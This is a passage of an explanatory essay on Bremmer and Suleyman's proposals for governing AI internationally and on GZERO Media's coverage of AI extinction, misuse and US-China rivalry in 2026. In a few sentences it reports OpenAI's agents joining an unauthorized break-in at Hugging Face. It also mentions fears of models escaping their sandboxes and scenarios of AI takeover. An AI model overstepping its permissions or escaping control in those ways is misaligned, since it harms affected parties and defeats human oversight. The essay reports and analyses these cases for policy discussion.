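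The International Labour Organization has a better design. Each country's delegation has two government representatives, one employer representative and one worker representative, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Industry therefore gets a quarter of the seats, and workers, who can oppose it, get the same number. Companies know things about their models that governments don't, which is a good reason to make them disclose information and testify, even if Walt is right about who has the power. The case for making them signatories depends on something closer to the technopolar claim.

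Impermeable governance is the hardest to achieve. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that every country's emissions cuts help the climate, but a single "breakout" algorithm could do enormous damage wherever it came from. They therefore want a system of rules that covers every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to users, and that is easy to join and hard to leave.

A climate agreement with 98% compliance would be a great success, but the same rate would not reliably contain dangerous AI models. Suppose 20 developers could each build such a model, and each has a 98% chance of containing it in any given year. If those chances are independent, the chance that no model escapes is 67% over one year and 13% over five.

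Open-weight models make the problem worse. Bremmer and Suleyman expected free equivalents of leading models to appear "just two or three years" after the originals. In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An official who finds a dangerous model online can order a website to delete it, but can't recall copies already downloaded. Watertight governance therefore looks impossible. A few months' warning is still useful because it is enough time to patch a good deal of software, but buying time is a much smaller goal than the one in the essay.

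### A scientific panel

A published letter fairly objected that the essay ignored earlier policy work. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed "starting from scratch". They discussed the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima process, but not the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO adopted in 2021. They also left out the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020 with sponsorship from Canada and France, although its backers had first imagined it as the kind of scientific body the essay calls for. The Carnegie Endowment found that the partnership had not achieved an authoritative role and was unlikely to soon, partly because members must endorse the OECD principles. Bremmer and Suleyman's plan needs China, so a similar condition for membership could weaken it too.

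The scientific body would be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which the UN's member states commission assessments of climate research. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes a panel convened by the UN but independent of any government. The panel would assess AI's capabilities and risks, forecast scenarios, consider technical solutions and advise negotiators, but it would not make rules.

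Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the case to a wider public that October in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller outline. Its seven authors included Bremmer, Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*, the panel's questions would include which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. Companies like the two that Suleyman and Amodei were running hold much of that information.

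The timing was deliberate because Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit. The governments at the summit didn't create the panel, but they commissioned a scientific report from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which was published in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

Bremmer had a more direct route through the UN. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed him to the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts that also included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), included a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund to help poorer countries. The report did not recommend a new international agency with powers of its own. The best argument for working through the UN was the group's finding that the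 seven G7 countries had joined all of the most prominent existing efforts to govern AI internationally, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on international law and AI, recounts this finding.

That same month, governments accepted the idea of a panel, and the General Assembly set it up in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to report every year on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do.

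This is the plan's clearest success, though Bremmer deserves only part of the credit because many others backed the idea. The panel's annual report also addresses a weakness of the IPCC, whose assessments come out every six to seven years. The Carnegie Endowment warned that an AI report produced at that pace would be out of date by the time it was published. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every seven months, as METR has estimated, it grows about a thousandfold in six years but only about threefold in one. Access is a harder problem, because the panel can't make companies open their models to it, and the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, voted against appointing its members.

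### An arms control arrangement for the United States and China

The second proposal draws on the Cold War. As Eurasia Group describes it, the United States, China and their largest technology companies would set up a monitoring and verification system to stop the uncontrolled spread of AI that could cause wars, threaten governments or endanger humanity. The system would focus on advanced chips and the data centers that house them, and a third party might police the limits.

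The essay is a little awkward here, because it also dismisses nuclear arms control as an outdated comparison. Both points can be right, since inspectors can count chips and data centers but not copies of software. Hardware limits become less effective over time, though. Bremmer and Suleyman note that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. A limit set at GPT-3's size would not have covered those models.

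Official talks have produced little by comparison. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Each country backed the other's resolution on AI at the UN that year, but neither resolution was binding. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was worthwhile, but it required neither side to give up anything it wanted to do and included no way to verify compliance. The two governments had not held a second round of the Geneva talks when Biden left office.

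No agreement between the two governments currently provides for inspecting chips or data centers. Neither signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of November 2026. Bremmer expected this part of the plan to be the hardest. In the 2023 video, he said he didn't believe anyone could set it up at the time, but he wanted leaders to start talking so they would have tools ready when the first crises came. His firm was no more hopeful in its "Ungoverned AI" forecast five months later.

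### A Geotechnology Stability Board

The third body, a Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to crises. Bremmer and Suleyman model it on the Financial Stability Board, in which central bankers, finance ministries and regulators look for weaknesses in the global financial system and coordinate responses. The new board would do the same for AI, with support from national regulators and direct contact with the biggest technology companies. It would have "clear authority" to take down an extremely dangerous open-source model, or to direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this means some online censorship.

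The comparison doesn't support powers like these. The Financial Stability Board can't order its members to do anything, and relies on them to carry out what they have agreed. Banks aren't members. The board works as well as it does because the national regulators behind it already have strong legal powers over banks. Few countries have such powers over AI developers. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) describes financial regulators as working "largely above normal politics" because everyone recognizes how important stability is. But governments created the board in 2009, after a crash had made the harm from instability clear.

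Nothing comparable exists for AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could be useful, and so could the minimum standards for internal controls due in January 2027. But the accord is between only one government and companies, and it has no authority over anyone who stays out.

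The Paris Call comes closer in form, because companies and states signed the same text, as Bremmer and Suleyman had asked. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, where Suleyman now works. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, which a stability board would need. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits and commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate". Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

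Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market and fine its provider, according to The Next Web, but it can't take a model down worldwide.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, governments had no common body to turn to. *The Power of Crisis* implies that an incident like this should push rivals to cooperate. The Paris Call followed within four months, but neither the United States nor China signed it, evidently because the break-in hadn't frightened them enough.

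## Which AI dangers do Bremmer and GZERO Media stress today?

Bremmer doubts that AI will wipe out humanity by itself. He worries more about people using it to cause a catastrophe, and about technology companies making decisions for everyone else while almost nobody governs them. GZERO Media interviews people who take the danger of extinction much more seriously than he does.

In a video on the geopolitics of AI, Bremmer called himself "an enthusiast" and said AI excited him more than anything since the internet. He said he wasn't concerned about the upside because companies were already putting huge sums and all their effort into it. He had reasoned similarly in his 2023 column for GZERO Media, where he expected rapid progress without any help from policymakers. This is a sensible reason to concentrate on the dangers, since companies profit from AI's benefits but have much less incentive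 to prevent harm to other people.

### The extinction debate of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps improving itself. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). It became much more controversial when it was backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

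Bremmer responded within days. On September 14, in *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), he argued that the AI risks dominating the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about. Two days later he published a column on the wave of doomsday rhetoric, *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026), whose headline continues "Depends on who you ask. (And when you ask them.)" An episode of his GZERO Media explainer series, *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), summarized his position on September 18. He thinks AI alone is unlikely to end the world, and that the greater danger may be people using it to set off a disaster they can't stop.

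Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of the risk ranging from 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

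Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, explains that the guesses are so wild because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds of extinction. The percentages express personal confidence and shouldn't be read like lottery odds. He still thinks the danger deserves discussion, because the consequences would be enormous even if the chance were tiny. His point is also a problem for Bremmer, because without a way to measure the chance of extinction, nobody can show that it is small enough to rank below other risks.

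Bremmer and Hubinger disagree less than the headlines suggest, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade also thinks it probably won't happen. But a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. A hypothetical man-made pandemic with a 50% chance of killing 100 million people in the same decade amounts to 50 million. On these numbers, the pandemic is the bigger risk only if the chance of extinction is below about 0.6%. So to put misuse first, Bremmer needs either a much lower estimate of extinction than Hubinger's or some other reason, such as that governments know better what to do about misuse. His profession may also influence him, because a 10% risk spread evenly over a decade is only about 1% a year, which is easy to leave off an annual list of risks.

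They also seem to disagree about what AI could do without a person setting out to cause harm. Hubinger's fear would come true only if developers built systems far more capable than today's and those systems pursued unintended aims before anyone had learned to prevent it. Hubinger thinks this is quite possible and, according to Gunitsky, complained that Anthropic had no plan for alignment. The explainer treats human action as the larger danger. For now the evidence favors Bremmer, because the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, and in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had already joined a break-in that nobody had told them to carry out.

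Saying that your employer has no plan is terrible advertising, especially ten weeks before the company sells shares to the public, so Hubinger's side has a good answer to the suspicion that talk of doom is marketing. Paul Christiano's warning carries weight because he has changed his view. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to make it safe, but he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But people in the industry have raised false alarms before. Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

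Coxon's argument was mostly about competition. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* recounts that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Fortune (2026) describes the companies' more flattering version of this belief, which is that no rival would be as responsible, so the safest course is to get there first. Every company can believe this at the same time, in which case none of them slows down.

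This largely undermines Bremmer's distinction between AI acting alone and people triggering a catastrophe, because a company that rushes a dangerous model into use is also a group of people starting something they can't control. Coxon added that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone, which is close to what Bremmer has argued since 2023.

### What people could do with AI

Bremmer has warned about misuse for years. At an earlier Davos discussion, GZERO Media reported, he said that AI tools "can become weapons in the wrong hands" and that rogue actors were more powerful than ever. In his 2023 column for GZERO Media, he wrote that one "malign or 'breakout' model" would be enough to cause havoc worldwide, a warning that covered both deliberate misuse and loss of control. By September 2026 he ranked human misuse above AI acting alone. The main misuse fear in Top Risks in 2023 was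 faked content, whereas his program now covers biological weapons.

Two days after the explainer, he interviewed Annie Jacobsen, a journalist known for a book about how a nuclear war might unfold. They discussed whether safeguards can keep up as AI makes advanced scientific knowledge easier to get, according to GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026).

An attacker needs knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the disease to use a biological weapon. AI can increase the danger a lot even if it helps only with knowledge. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of working out what to do and, after that, a 0.5% chance of doing it. The overall chance of success is one in 2,000. If AI raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance rises to nine in 2,000, even though the laboratory work is as hard as before. AI could also tempt more people to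 try. A defense that makes the practical steps harder, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still work against all these attackers.

Recent cyberattacks support Bremmer's argument that AI makes harm easier, though they are far from an uncontrollable catastrophe. In November 2026, CyberScoop wrote that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. AI had made existing methods faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

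### Who decides, and who pays

In *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), a video from August 31, Bremmer called AI one of the most politically charged issues in America and said that almost nobody was governing it. An AP-NORC poll published in October supports the first claim, with 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, saying AI was developing too fast. The second claim is about right for Washington, where Congress had passed none of its main proposals on advanced AI by early December. But it is too strong for Europe, where the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, four weeks before the video.

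In October Bremmer responded to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the public needs to accept that AI will cause harm, because the benefits outweigh the costs. The last part of the response's title, *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (2026), points to the weakness in Altman's reasoning. Suppose an AI product earns its makers and customers $100 billion and costs other people $40 billion. The benefits outweigh the costs, but the people who lost $40 billion are still worse off unless somebody compensates them, and they had no say in the matter. Altman's argument would be much stronger if it included a way to compensate them.

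Bremmer's most recent concern is broader. In *How AI is changing what it means to be human* (2026), a video from November 30, he asked how far people want to integrate AI into themselves as it overtakes them at intellectual tasks, and whether they are ready for how this could affect their identities and thinking. He also asked what would happen to money, status and free time if AI freed people from productive work. He warned that "we are in service to the technology" if society doesn't deal with these questions.

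The question about identity continues the argument of "AI eats its users", although the argument no longer depends on how chatbots make money. An honest assistant with no advertising could still leave people out of practice at thinking. The question about work is a bigger change, because in January Bremmer and Kupchan said mass replacement of workers wasn't imminent. The two positions are compatible if Bremmer is now looking further ahead. Losing a job frees someone from work only if they still have an income, so the questions of who owns the AI and who shares in its profits should come before the question of how people will spend their time.

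### The race with China

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Bremmer said there was "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. GZERO Media described a situation with no governance framework and no coordination, "only escalation and acceleration". In a series it runs with Microsoft, it also credited technology companies with stepping in to promote the rule of law. In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (September 28, 2026), Bremmer wrote that the two countries seemed to be heading for confrontation instead of cooperation.

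Lack of trust explains some of this, but it doesn't make an agreement impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly trusted each other when they signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, but they used satellites to check each other's compliance. There is no equally good way to check compliance with an AI agreement.

The United States and China also show small signs of a shared interest. Gunitsky notes that in September China's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. American researchers had the same worry. But around the same time, China's minister of state security wrote that American AI seriously threatened Chinese infrastructure. A government that sees the other country's AI as a weapon will find it hard to treat an escaped model as a common problem, so Bremmer's pessimism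 seems justified for now.

He nonetheless thinks cooperation is necessary. In *Why AI needs a global referee* (July 2026), he said that oversight "can't just be the tech companies" and "can't just be the US government". Start-ups already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap and increasingly competitive, so he thinks one country's rules won't work. He wants governments to monitor AI together, warn each other of threats and prevent harmful uses.

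He overstates the case against acting alone. The most capable public models are still American, so American rules could cover new dangers where they are likely to appear first. A country can also restrict which foreign models its companies use. But neither measure would stop someone elsewhere from running a dangerous model.

His argument raises doubts about American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. If Chinese models are good enough for start-ups to choose, the controls haven't kept China out of the market, though they may have slowed it down. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy every chip they wanted, so the models' popularity doesn't show whether the controls are worthwhile.

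### Guests and commentators

GZERO World, Bremmer's interview program, had given extinction plenty of attention before Coxon resigned. In May 2025 his guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and leads the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo argued that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind focused too much on beating each other and too little on safety (GZERO Media, 2025). He had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies race to superintelligence, ignore safety measures and lose control of their systems. *AI 2027* predicts that AI's impact will "exceed that of the Industrial Revolution", according to GZERO Media's *AI superintelligence is coming. Should we be worried?*

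The scenario looked extreme to many people at the time. In November 2026 Kokotajlo's group forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The forecast doesn't show that such systems would turn on people, but if it is right, there is much less time to find out whether they would.

In December 2025, Hinton told Bremmer that AI could eliminate millions of jobs, destabilize societies and eventually take over, and that companies were sidelining safety (GZERO Media, 2025). He shares Bremmer's concern about jobs but not his doubts that machines will act on their own.

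Tristan Harris, a former ethicist at Google and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, holds views closer to Bremmer's. In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, he discussed the danger of companies releasing powerful tools without guardrails as they race to build a "god in a box". In his introduction, according to GZERO Media's transcript, Bremmer said the course social media had taken wasn't inevitable, blamed choices by "a small handful of companies", and asked whether AI would go the same way. The program aired in late December 2025, just before Top Risks made the same comparison. Bremmer's view is more hopeful than Hinton's, because if choices caused the damage, different choices or better laws could prevent it next time.

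GZERO also has a video series, GZERO AI, which began as a weekly program and was still on the site's menu at the end of November 2026. One commentary in the series described a "historic land grab" for data, in which AI companies take whatever they can from the public internet. The speaker said that anything a person has posted publicly is in the training data of at least one model. That is probably too strong, because developers discard a lot of what they collect, but few people who have written online are likely to have been left out entirely. The speaker also cited the human labor, energy and water that go into AI, which a model uses even if it never does anything dangerous.

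Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament who co-hosts the series, argued that governments must include military use in their AI safety talks, GZERO Media reported. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the UN's new scientific panel covers only non-military AI. In November 2026, governments took a first step by agreeing at a UN conference in Geneva to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Their experts have two years to write a text, The Science Diplomat reported, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding.
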